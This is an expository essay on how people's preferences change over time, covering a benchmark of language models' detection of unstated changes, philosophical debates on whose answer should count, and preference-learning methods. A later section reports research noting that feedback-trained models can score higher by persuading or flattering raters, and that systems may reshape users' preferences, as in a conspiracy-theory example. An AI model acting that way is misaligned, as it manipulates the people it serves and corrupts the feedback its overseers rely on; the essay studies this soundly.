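In all these cases, people's verdicts could change while their preferences stayed the same. When preferences do change, an assistant that remembers months of conversation may keep relying on an answer the person would no longer give. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect such changes when the person never states them.

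Real conversations don't record when a preference changed, so the researchers generated six months of conversation for each of 360 invented users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, and the conversations mentioned the events without stating the new preferences. In one example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and begins to prefer direct advice. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the most suitable of five replies, and one of the wrong ones suits her old preference.

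The benchmark contains 4,245 questions, 59% of them about preferences that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, with 52.8% correct, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

When wrong, every model chose the outdated reply disproportionately often, but on average the effect was small. That reply accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The models had trouble identifying people's preferences whether or not they had changed, so failing to notice change explains only a small part of their errors.

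Li and colleagues isolated that failure better in a smaller test of two newer models. For 200 questions, they kept only the parts of the history about the old preference, the life event and any later expression of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models were given all the relevant conversations but often did not infer what the event implied.

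Better search through past conversations is unlikely to solve this problem. A conversation about a promotion may never mention how the user likes to discuss ideas, so a search for that preference will miss the conversation. When the researchers replaced the full history with the ten passages that best matched the question's wording, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%.

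People don't always find the inference obvious either. Three annotators read the user's messages about the life event, along with the old preference, and chose the likely new one from five options. The majority picked the intended answer on 87% of the 60 questions, and all three picked it on 70%. These figures measure agreement between annotators about an invented person. Only a real chief executive could say whether she still enjoyed Socratic discussion.

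To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this standard, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences. An assistant that assumed a person's preferences were unchanged after one of these events would usually have been right, but the same assumption would make it fail most of the benchmark's questions.

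Even the 17.5% may include response noise. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for no lasting reason, independently of the others, about 18% of events would meet the standard even if no preference had changed. That would be a lot of noise for a seven-point scale, but a single pair of ratings cannot rule it out. Participants also rated their preferences again when a planned experience had not happened, and the researchers have released the data. If ratings moved just as often in those cases, the experiences probably did not cause the changes.

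## Which of a person's conflicting answers should count

Knowing that someone's answer has changed does not settle which answer to act on. Some conflicts are easy to resolve. If two answers differ only because of response noise, both are imperfect measurements of one preference, and asking more often will reveal it. If the two questions measured different things, both answers may be correct. Philosophers have concentrated on the harder case, in which a person sincerely wants incompatible things at different times.

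### The latest answer

People usually follow a person's latest answer. Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) gives the example of a man who has always wanted rock and roll played on his fiftieth birthday. A week beforehand, his tastes change and he wants easy listening instead. Adding up his wishes over a lifetime would favor rock and roll, which he no longer wants to hear.

The example illustrates the philosopher Richard Brandt's objection to the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their desires. Brandt defended a version of this theory in 1979 but had abandoned it by 1982 because he saw no satisfactory way to handle desires that change. Counting past desires would favor the unwanted rock and roll. Counting only present desires also fails, as another of Heathwood's cases shows. Someone wants to play pushpin, a children's game, today, but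 will want poetry from tomorrow until he dies. A permanent supply of pushpin would not make him better off.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines why past desires seem to stop giving us reasons to act. Many desires are meant to apply only while they last. A person who wants to swim when the Moon rises usually means "if I still feel like it". Other desires rest on a value judgement that the person later rejects, and it seems rational to ignore these too. But between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, whatever he might want later, and he lost this desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. He thinks most people would still find it hard to believe that he had a strong reason to write poems in later life.

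Ignoring past desires, however, makes it harder to explain why a person must give future desires the same weight as present ones. Parfit imagines paying for fifty years into a fund to save Venice and then losing interest in the city. If a desire counts equally whenever he has it, fifty years of strong desire could outweigh everything he wants in the few years he has left, and it would be irrational to stop paying. Most people would let him stop. But if a desire can stop counting just because it is past, the desires he will have in ten years might also count for less just because they are in the future.

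A person's latest answer looks least trustworthy when they are dying. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Bill, who has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without religious comfort, but who is terrified in his last minutes and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values have not changed and that fear, like temptation, is keeping him from acting on them as he usually would. He compares Bill with Brenda, another atheist, who finds God after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest. Few people would object to calling one for her. If Pettigrew is right, the latest answer should count only as evidence of what the person now values, and a nurse who had just met Bill and Brenda could hardly tell whose request reflected their values.

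### Past pain and pain to come

Sometimes a person's latest answer differs from an earlier one even though their tastes and information are the same. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital for an operation that is safe but extremely painful. Patients have to stay awake for it, and a drug then removes their memory of it. A nurse tells him that either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours, and he expects most people to share his preference.

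Yet a week earlier, the same patient would surely have chosen the one-hour operation. It gives higher total utility on both dates because it involves nine fewer hours of pain. His preference changes because he cares more about pain that is still to come, though he dislikes pain as much as before.

Parfit argues that people's inability to change the past does not explain why they care less about past pain, because they also dread future pain they cannot prevent. A prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon does not feel as though the torture were already over. Parfit used the case against the principle that the timing of an experience cannot matter to a rational person. Eleven years later, in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said he was inclined to think that the passage of time is a myth, a view that supports caring equally about past and future pain.

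Philosophers still disagree about whether the bias towards the future is justified. Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, argues that the recent counterexamples justify rejecting it only in part, while Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that people's attitudes to time are surprisingly hard to justify. Justified or not, the bias affects how to read answers given after an unpleasant experience. A patient with a perfect memory of a painful procedure might still judge it leniently because it is over, and that judgement would be a poor guide to whether they should go through it again.

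### The earlier answer

People sometimes have good reason to fear that they will change for the worse. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he loses his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse because the older man differs so much from the younger one that he cannot release her from her promise to the younger one.

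A second argument for the earlier answer comes from an example of Thomas Nagel's that Parfit discusses. A young man values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he weighed both sets equally, he would give what he considers worthless the same weight as what he considers worthwhile. Parfit calls this clearly irrational and concludes that people must act on the values they now accept.

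In twenty years, though, the older man can use the same argument to dismiss the values of his youth. Each man can follow Parfit's conclusion when it is his turn to choose, but it doesn't help a doctor or researcher who has both answers and must pick one. The nobleman's wife is better placed, because her husband told her what to do if his answers conflicted. People who state a preference in advance rarely add such an instruction, but it would be easy to ask them for one.

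This rule is hardest to defend when a person later suffers for their earlier decision. Many of the women in Christensen-Szalanski's childbirth study preferred to avoid anaesthesia but changed their minds once they were in active labour. A doctor who always followed the earlier answer would have to refuse them pain relief while they asked for it.

### The answer of whoever lives with the result

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay £50 now to visit a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the visit today but probably won't at ninety. It seems obvious that he should decide based on the tastes he will have at ninety.

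The rule is harder to apply when the choice itself determines who will live with the result. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. If people's preferences between two lives settled which was better for them, each of these lives would be better than the other. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that we should stop treating such preferences as settling the matter. Bykvist instead proposes comparing how the person would feel about each life while leading it, which makes how a married person imagines single life irrelevant.

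In an example adapted from Pettigrew, a reader chooses between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. If she reads the bleak novel, she will rate having read it at 3 and having read the cheerful one instead at 1. If she reads the cheerful novel, she will rate that at 8 and the bleak one at 5. She will be glad of her choice either way. Under Bykvist's rule, however, she should read the cheerful novel, because she would rate it at 8 after reading it but would rate the bleak one at only 3 after reading that. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a decision therefore cannot show that it was the better one.

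This rule also seems to reward people for lowering their standards. Pettigrew describes someone who can either work to reduce the oppression in the world or change their values until it no longer bothers them. If changing their values would leave them more content, they will approve of that choice once they are living with the result. People who object to the choice have to appeal to the person's earlier values, which don't count under this rule.

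### A weighted combination

Pettigrew proposes giving every self a say. He treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. Each option gets a score:

score = w₁ × past utility + w₂ × present utility + w₃ × future utility,

where the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person calculates this score for each possible outcome and averages the scores, using the probabilities they now believe.

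His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She has never cared much for conformity, so her past and present selves give police work a utility of 2. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, so as an experienced officer she would give it 18. All her selves would give the conservation job 6.

| Weight on Aneri's future self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
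|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |
| 25% | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 18 = 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 33% | 0.67 × 2 + 0.33 × 18 = 7.3 | 6 | Police |

Aneri should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how people set these weights, but he suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, through shared memories and beliefs or through similar values. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell similarly proposes taking account of a desire's average strength and how long the person has held it.

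Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago, which amounts to giving past selves no weight. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics at a university that accepted her because of that earlier work. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her past selves some weight in return, just as a student might go to university partly because her late grandmother, who worked hard for her education, wanted her to. The example makes Brandt's rule look too strict, but it gives Blandine little guidance on how much weight her past selves deserve.

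A more serious difficulty is that the utilities can't be meaningfully averaged unless they are on the same scale, just as Celsius temperatures can't be averaged with Fahrenheit ones. If Aneri's 18 as an enthusiastic officer is equivalent to only 10 on her current scale, her future self would need more than half the weight, rather than a quarter, before she should join the police.

The result can also depend on how finely the options are described. Pettigrew illustrates this with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It could be a biopic, which Maura would rate at 3 and Noni at −5, or a political drama, with the ratings reversed. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind she likes, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying at home. Averaging these expectations favours going. But if they first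 average their ratings of each kind of film, both kinds score −1, and they should stay at home. The same conflict can arise with one person's successive selves. Pettigrew proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about.

Even then, the combined answer depends on when the person works it out. Answers are weighted by how close they are to the present self, so after ten years in the police, Aneri would give the most weight to the officer's answer. Weighting reduces the conflict between the answers but doesn't remove it.

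### The answer an informed and reflective person would give

In his 1979 theory, Brandt counted only rational desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define these as desires that would survive exposure to all the relevant available information "in an ideally vivid way". This standard works well for simple mistakes. A thirsty hiker who learns that a river is polluted no longer wants to drink from it. Most of the students who chose the longer cold-water trial would presumably have chosen the shorter one if they had seen the two pain profiles side by side.

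Even a fully informed person might give different answers at different times. Heathwood points out that such a person's basic preferences can change without any incoherence. The man with the birthday party, for example, knew all about both kinds of music.

Parfit offers a thought experiment in which information and imagination make no difference. A volunteer decides whether to accept a pain for the sake of a pleasure, and imagines both as vividly as he can before he learns when they will happen. He declines when told that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away, but accepts when told that the order was a mistake and the pleasure would come first. Parfit thought this change of preference likely. If he was right, a bias toward the near future can survive ideal reflection, and so can the preference reversals it causes as events get closer.

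The rule may also lead others to give people things they do not want. Heathwood argues that getting something a person would want if they were better informed is not necessarily good for them if they never come to want it.

### Experiences that change the person who judges them

People can learn some things about an experience only by having it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if having it teaches people what it is like and changes what they value. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. A childless person cannot know how much they would value being a parent, so they seem unable to make the comparison that a rational decision requires.

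The main reply, which Pettigrew gives, is to treat this as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a woman judges from other parents that parenthood has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her later self and a 40% chance of being worth 1. Its expected value to that self is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, even though she cannot imagine what either outcome would be like. She can then weigh this figure against what she values now.

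Paul objects that someone who decides this way is deferring to other people's values, which alienates them from their own choice. Sarah Moss objects that beliefs based only on sparse statistics are not knowledge. Pettigrew accepts that careless use of statistics is unjustified, but argues that people can form justified probabilities from them and that these are good enough for making a decision. This seems right for decisions people cannot avoid, such as whether to have children, because remaining childless is also a choice with consequences they cannot fully imagine.

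Probabilities do not help with Paul's other problem, which is that a choice may change people's values, and they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. According to Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this objection to the idea that a government may steer people's choices as long as those people would judge themselves better off.

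Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait. This hardly seems a reason to conceive now. But approval that results from a change sometimes has value. People who learn the violin may come to love music they once found dull, and nobody thinks their new enjoyment is a mistake.

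### Advance directives in dementia

In 1993 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days. He asked what her doctors should do if, while she was well, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the disease. For example, she might now catch pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin thought they should follow the directive, for two reasons. The first is that respecting people's autonomy includes respecting decisions they made while they were able to make them. The second concerns Margo's welfare and rests on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which Bae illustrates with golf in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. People who enjoy golf have an experiential interest in playing it, and those who don't enjoy it are missing nothing. Critical interests concern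 what makes a life go well as a whole, and people are worse off when these are not met. As *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains Dworkin's view, treating Margo would be cruel because it would impose on her a kind of life she had rejected. Her critical interests still count even if she has forgotten them.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her objections is that people may know too little when they write a directive. Her slides for *Advance Care Planning* list barriers to informed choice and people's limited ability to predict their quality of life with dementia. Research on other illnesses supports her. For example, patients still waiting for a kidney had underestimated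 their later quality of life. Treatment wishes also often change before any dementia begins, so a directive may record a wish that the person would have revised.

In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser also objects on moral grounds that ending a patient's life when nothing clearly threatens their present well-being conflicts with generally accepted duties to vulnerable people. She argues that doctors and families should instead consider how each option would affect the patient now, and reject those that would be painful or distressing.

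One of the two objections can apply without the other. Suppose Margo had nursed her own mother through dementia and had written that the directive should apply even if she seemed happy. She would then have known roughly what to expect, and only the moral objection would remain. Dworkin can reply that people may judge their lives as a whole, as van Gogh might have thought his paintings worth his suffering. But van Gogh could have made that judgement while he suffered, whereas Margo no longer holds the view for which she would die, and she enjoys the life she would lose. Dresser has the stronger case when the patient is contented. Her case is weaker when the patient is in distress, because concern for present well-being could then also count against prolonging life.

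Pettigrew's weights would not resolve the dispute, because they depend on which self is the present one. The healthy Margo who signs the directive could give little weight to a later self who shares few of her memories and values. From the later Margo's position, the earlier self would get less weight for the same reason.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and she questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. If she is right about a particular patient, that patient's present wishes can express values as well as enjoyment, and doctors would need to find out what the patient still cares about before turning to the directive.

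### Telling a legitimate change from one to discount

Each of these rules needs a way to tell which changes to respect and which to discount. The most natural test is whether the change came from reflection. Parfit lets people ignore a desire they lost by changing their mind about what is worth wanting, unless they regard the change as a corruption. But the earlier and later selves often disagree about whether a change was growth or corruption, and the older nobleman presumably thinks he has become sensible.

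Whether someone has learned a relevant fact is a more neutral test, since both selves can usually agree on the answer. People also discount changes that come from exhaustion, fear or pain, as Pettigrew does with Bill's request for a priest.

Manipulation is a reason to discount a change because of its origin. An outside cause alone doesn't make a change suspect, since the *Pietà* changed Brenda without anyone manipulating her. But an influence can be suspect even when there is no manipulator. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a brief about AI systems trained on human preferences, notes that people's preferences may have adapted to constrained circumstances, and that norms can arise from addiction or imbalances of power. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

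These tests often disagree about the same change.

| Change | Reason to respect it | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in active labour asks for anaesthesia | She now knows how bad the pain is | Pain may leave little room for reflection |
| Brenda converts | She was calm, and nobody manipulated her | She learned no new fact about God |
| A person becomes content with very little | They know their life well and have had years to reflect | They may have given up wanting what they could not get |
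| A participant in a kidney study adopts a simpler rule | They may have worked out what matters to them | They may be tired of the task |

Temporary causes are the easiest to check, because researchers can wait for them to pass and ask again. But a temporary change in preference, like the one in the childbirth study, may still deserve respect while it lasts, because the women in labour had to bear the pain and could not postpone the decision. Waiting does not help with people who have adapted to deprivation, because the cause is still there. A better test would be to give them real alternatives and see whether they still want so little.

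## Preference models that let answers vary with time

In preference learning, researchers fit a model of what people want to their ratings or choices, in order to predict them or to train an AI system. Most such models use one fixed set of scores for all of a person's answers, regardless of when they gave them. If someone chose A seven times and then B three times, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those ten answers gives A a .70 chance of being chosen next. That could be too low if the Bs were slips, and far too high if the person has changed their mind. Researchers have built separate models for slips, changes of mind, people who are still discovering what they like, and people whose preferences the AI system affects. Each model improves predictions only when its assumption about the cause is right.

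### Correcting for slips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat inconsistency purely as response noise. They assume that people have fixed preferences but that each recorded answer has a probability ε, below one half, of being reversed. They apply this assumption to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model.

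Training normally minimises a loss, L, which is small when the model gives the recorded answer a high probability. Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded answer) − ε × L(opposite answer)] ÷ (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the true answer is A, and the recorded answer is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. When we average the corrected loss over these two cases, the L(B) terms cancel and L(A) is multiplied by [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ÷ (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average corrected loss is therefore L(A), the same loss the model would have if nobody had made a mistake.

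For a single pair of options, the correction reduces to simple arithmetic:

corrected probability of A = (recorded share of A − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε).

With a flip rate of 20%, if seven out of ten recorded answers are A, the estimated share that would be A without flips is (.7 − .2) ÷ .6 = .83. This is higher than the recorded .70 because flips move an uneven split closer to 50/50.

Slips also destroy information that the formula cannot restore. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, at a flip rate of ε, training needs roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many answers to reach the same guaranteed accuracy. In the larger kidney study, departures from the usual answer ranged from 6% to 20%. Flip rates at those two ends would require 1.3 and 2.8 times as many answers, and a rate of 40% would require 25 times as many.

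The method assumes that the flip rate is known and is the same for every pair. Neither assumption fits the kidney studies well, since people there almost never departed from their usual answer on easy pairs. If someone truly chooses A nine times out of ten and never flips, assuming a 20% flip rate gives a corrected probability of (.9 − .2) ÷ .6 = 1.17. Because this is above 1, training would keep pushing the model towards certainty. The Bradley-Terry model also already allows for inconsistent answers when two options are close, so treating all of a person's inconsistency as flips would correct for some of it twice.

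Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a language model that continued the openings of film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier that preferred positive reviews in place of a person, then flipped 40% of its choices at random. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of .88, while the corrected version reached .99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean data. The test was favourable to the method because the flips followed its assumptions exactly.

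They also ran a dialogue test on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, assuming a flip rate of 10%. The correction improved a Llama 2 model's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. Without repeated answers from the same raters, nobody can tell whether 10% was the right rate or whether the gain came from removing slips.

Later methods try to work without a known flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adds a setting that controls how much different pairs count in training, though this setting may still need tuning for each task. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this method fails a stricter test of robustness, because a flipped answer can keep influencing the model no matter how low a probability the model assigns it.

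### Giving recent answers more weight

If people really change their minds, the correction for slips makes matters worse, because it treats the new answers as mistakes. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead let the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change over time and try to estimate the latest ones. They multiply each answer's loss by

weight = γ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the step at which the person answered, T is the present step and γ lies between 0 and 1. The most recent answer has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

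When γ is .8, the three Bs that follow the seven As have a total weight of 1 + .8 + .64 = 2.44, and the As have a total weight of .8³ + .8⁴ + … + .8⁹ = 2.02. The estimated chance of A falls from .70 to 2.02 ÷ (2.02 + 2.44) = .45.

Whether .45 is an improvement depends on why the person's answers had changed by the eighth question. Suppose they first chose A 90% of the time. They might have changed their mind and now choose A only 10% of the time. Or they might have been tired by the eighth question and picked whichever option took less thought, in which case they will choose A 90% of the time again after a rest.

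| Reason for the three Bs | True chance of A | Error with equal weights | Error with recent answers weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person changed | .10 | .60 | .35 |
| The person was tired | .90 | .20 | .45 |

Lowering γ to .5 drops the estimate to .12, which is almost exactly right if the person changed and badly wrong if they were tired. A smaller γ also leaves less evidence to work with. Ten answers weighted with γ at .8 are about as informative as seven equally weighted ones, and with γ at .5 they are about as informative as three.

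Son and colleagues derive a value for γ from the total amount that preferences could have moved over the period. The more they could have moved, the smaller γ should be. But a developer would have to know that amount in advance. The resulting guarantee is also weaker than the usual one for fixed preferences, because the guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of answers instead of the square root. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

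In their experiments with a Llama 2 model, the researchers created the changes in preference themselves. In one, they gradually blended survey opinions from the United States into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final opinions with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the date of each answer to the model's input made no meaningful difference. In other experiments, one automated scorer labelled the early data and another labelled the rest. Weighting helped by up to 20 percentage points when most labels changed and the change came late, and it did no harm when no labels changed.

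The survey answers came from real people, but no respondent actually switched from American to Brazilian opinions. More importantly, the experiments scored every method against the latest preferences, so they could show that giving later answers more weight helps identify a new preference, but not how much harm it does when those answers are the unreliable ones. The kidney data suggest that the gain would often be modest over a couple of weeks, because even in the least stable group most of the models' errors were present from the start.

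Exponential weighting remains a standard suggestion for outdated preference data, and *Controllable AI* (November 2026) cites it as the remedy. The paper adds that the usual penalty for moving too far from a trusted earlier model limits a language model's drift but does not correct an outdated reward.

An assistant that keeps working with the same person can also watch for changes in their preferences as they happen. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that to do this, it has to use the person's reactions to what it does. Suppose someone makes the same request throughout but switches once, at a random moment, from wanting one response to wanting another. Without these reactions, the assistant cannot tell when the switch happened. Its best plan is to change its response halfway through, which will be wrong about a quarter of the time on average. An assistant that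 corrects itself after the first complaint makes only one mistake per switch.

That result assumes that each reaction reveals what the person wants. If the person never changes but 10% of their reactions are slips, an assistant that always follows the latest reaction will be wrong about 10% of the time, and one that ignores the reactions will never be wrong.

Real people's ratings can also drift because their standards change. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined the scores that human evaluators gave a computer agent in real time as it learned a task. In longer tasks, similar behaviour did not reliably get similar scores. *Pref-GUIDE* attributes this to people rewarding effort early on and expecting results later. This is plausible, but the evidence is a visual comparison of the scores with a map of similar behaviour, and response noise would also scatter the scores.

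If standards do rise, learning from comparisons is a more natural remedy than flip correction or recency weighting. Suppose an evaluator first gives a clumsy attempt 6 and a good one 8, and an hour later gives the same attempts 4 and 6. Both scores have dropped, but the evaluator still prefers the good attempt. A model trained on which attempt scored higher at the same time would therefore receive consistent labels, and *Pref-GUIDE* proposes learning from comparisons for this reason.

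### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone trying out lunch places in a new city may ask for a different one each day without any slip or change of taste. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model how an assistant could help such a person. In the classic bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide their time between trying machines and playing the best one found so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

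1. The person asks for an option, based on how the earlier ones turned out.
2. The assistant sees the request and decides which option the person actually gets.
3. The person experiences the result, which the assistant does not see.

If the person already knows what they like and asks for it more often than for anything else, the assistant can simply provide the most requested option every time. The expected total loss from its mistakes then stays finite, however long the interaction continues.

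The same policy can fail someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose a familiar café is always worth 5 to them and a new one is worth 7 on average, but their first visit to the new one is worth only 2. They go back to the familiar café and keep asking for it, and the assistant concludes from the number of requests that they prefer it. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and an assistant can settle permanently on the worse option in this way, because the assistant mistakes the effect of an early disappointment for a stable preference.

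A better assistant sometimes overrides the request so that the person retries every option occasionally, but less and less often. As long as the person most often requests the option with the best record so far, the share of wrong choices falls towards zero. In a variant where the assistant had to either choose for the person or let them choose, a trained assistant learned a similar approach. It first gave the simulated person a range of options, then watched what they chose, and finally kept providing their apparent favourite.

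Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, with each choice earning a reward of 1 or 0. One kind of simulated person chose the option with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise chose at random. An assistant that modelled this strategy correctly increased the person's total reward by 2.1. An assistant trained for a more sophisticated learner reduced it by 2.2, and one that assumed the person already knew their preferences reduced it by 4.0. Help based on that last assumption was worse than no help for all but one of the learning strategies tested.

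The people who chose best alone were not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after it succeeds and switches after it fails does poorly alone, because even the best option sometimes fails. But the assistant can infer from each request whether their last choice succeeded. With the assistant's help, they did nearly as well as the best strategy could do unaided.

No real people took part in these experiments, and Chan and colleagues say more research is needed on how people actually learn their preferences. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), considers people who avoid risk and describes itself as a step towards more complex models of human behaviour. The model is better suited to choices whose results people find out, such as where to have lunch, than to those in the kidney studies, where participants never learned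 what happened to a patient and any learning they did came from reflection. It also keeps the value of each option to the person fixed, so it can represent someone discovering that they like the new café but not someone acquiring a taste for it.

### Preferences that the system can change

An assistant that keeps introducing someone to new things may change what they like as well as revealing it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process. In the standard version, the system observes a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state and a reward. One fixed function determines the reward. In the new version, the person's way of evaluating things, θ, can change too:

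chance of what comes next = T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

reward = R_θ(s, a, next s).

In the first line, an action can change the person as well as the world. In the second, the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. The model therefore does not define a best action until someone chooses which θ to evaluate actions with.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them and values the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each later one at +100. If the system stops, he reverts to his original views. The table applies the paper's eight objectives to three rounds, counting every round in which the system leaves Bob alone as 0.

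| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Value of always showing them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 3 × 100 = 300 | Show |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | 3 × −100 = −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | Leave alone |
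| Constrained real-time | Bob in each round, but the system may not alter his development | Ruled out | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Bob now, one round ahead | −100 | Leave alone |
| Privileged | The version of Bob that the designers consider correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Both versions of Bob, neither of whom may end up worse off than if left alone | −300 for the original Bob | Leave alone |

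Five of the objectives protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can have the same mathematical structure. Suppose a person finds violin practice a chore, worth −100, but would come to love it after one good lesson, and would lose interest again without encouragement. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so those five objectives would also stop an assistant from encouraging the violinist.

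The protective objectives can fail in other ways too. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns his preferences, it will keep him one under the initial-reward objective. The same objective can also lead the system to change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The system encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, though he then values each round at −10.

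Looking only one round ahead does not solve the problem either, because no single planning horizon avoids both clickbait and influence like Bob's conversion. Clickbait pleases people immediately but makes them trust the website less later, so a short-sighted system chooses it and a far-sighted one might not. Converting Bob yields a gain in real-time reward only from the third round, so only a system that plans that far ahead would do it.

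Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks in each round resemble real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has influenced them, and a model can score higher by persuading or flattering them. Recency weighting involves a similar choice. Son and colleagues say their method privileges present preferences, and note that future users will then use a model built on their past preferences.

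The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious, sometimes so cautious that doing nothing is the only acceptable action. Designers have to accept some excess caution or make contestable judgements about which influence is legitimate. The examples are toy models without human data, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change. Carroll and colleagues reasonably say that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because better measurement alone would not remove the dilemma. They are cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

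### Proposals to steer preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose to govern that influence. They argue that ParetoUD is too conservative because it compares each policy with doing nothing, so doing nothing always passes. They cite experiments to show that influence is already widespread. In one, on 689,003 Facebook users, altering people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who left Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies measured emotions, opinions and well-being, so they are indirect evidence about lasting changes in what people want.

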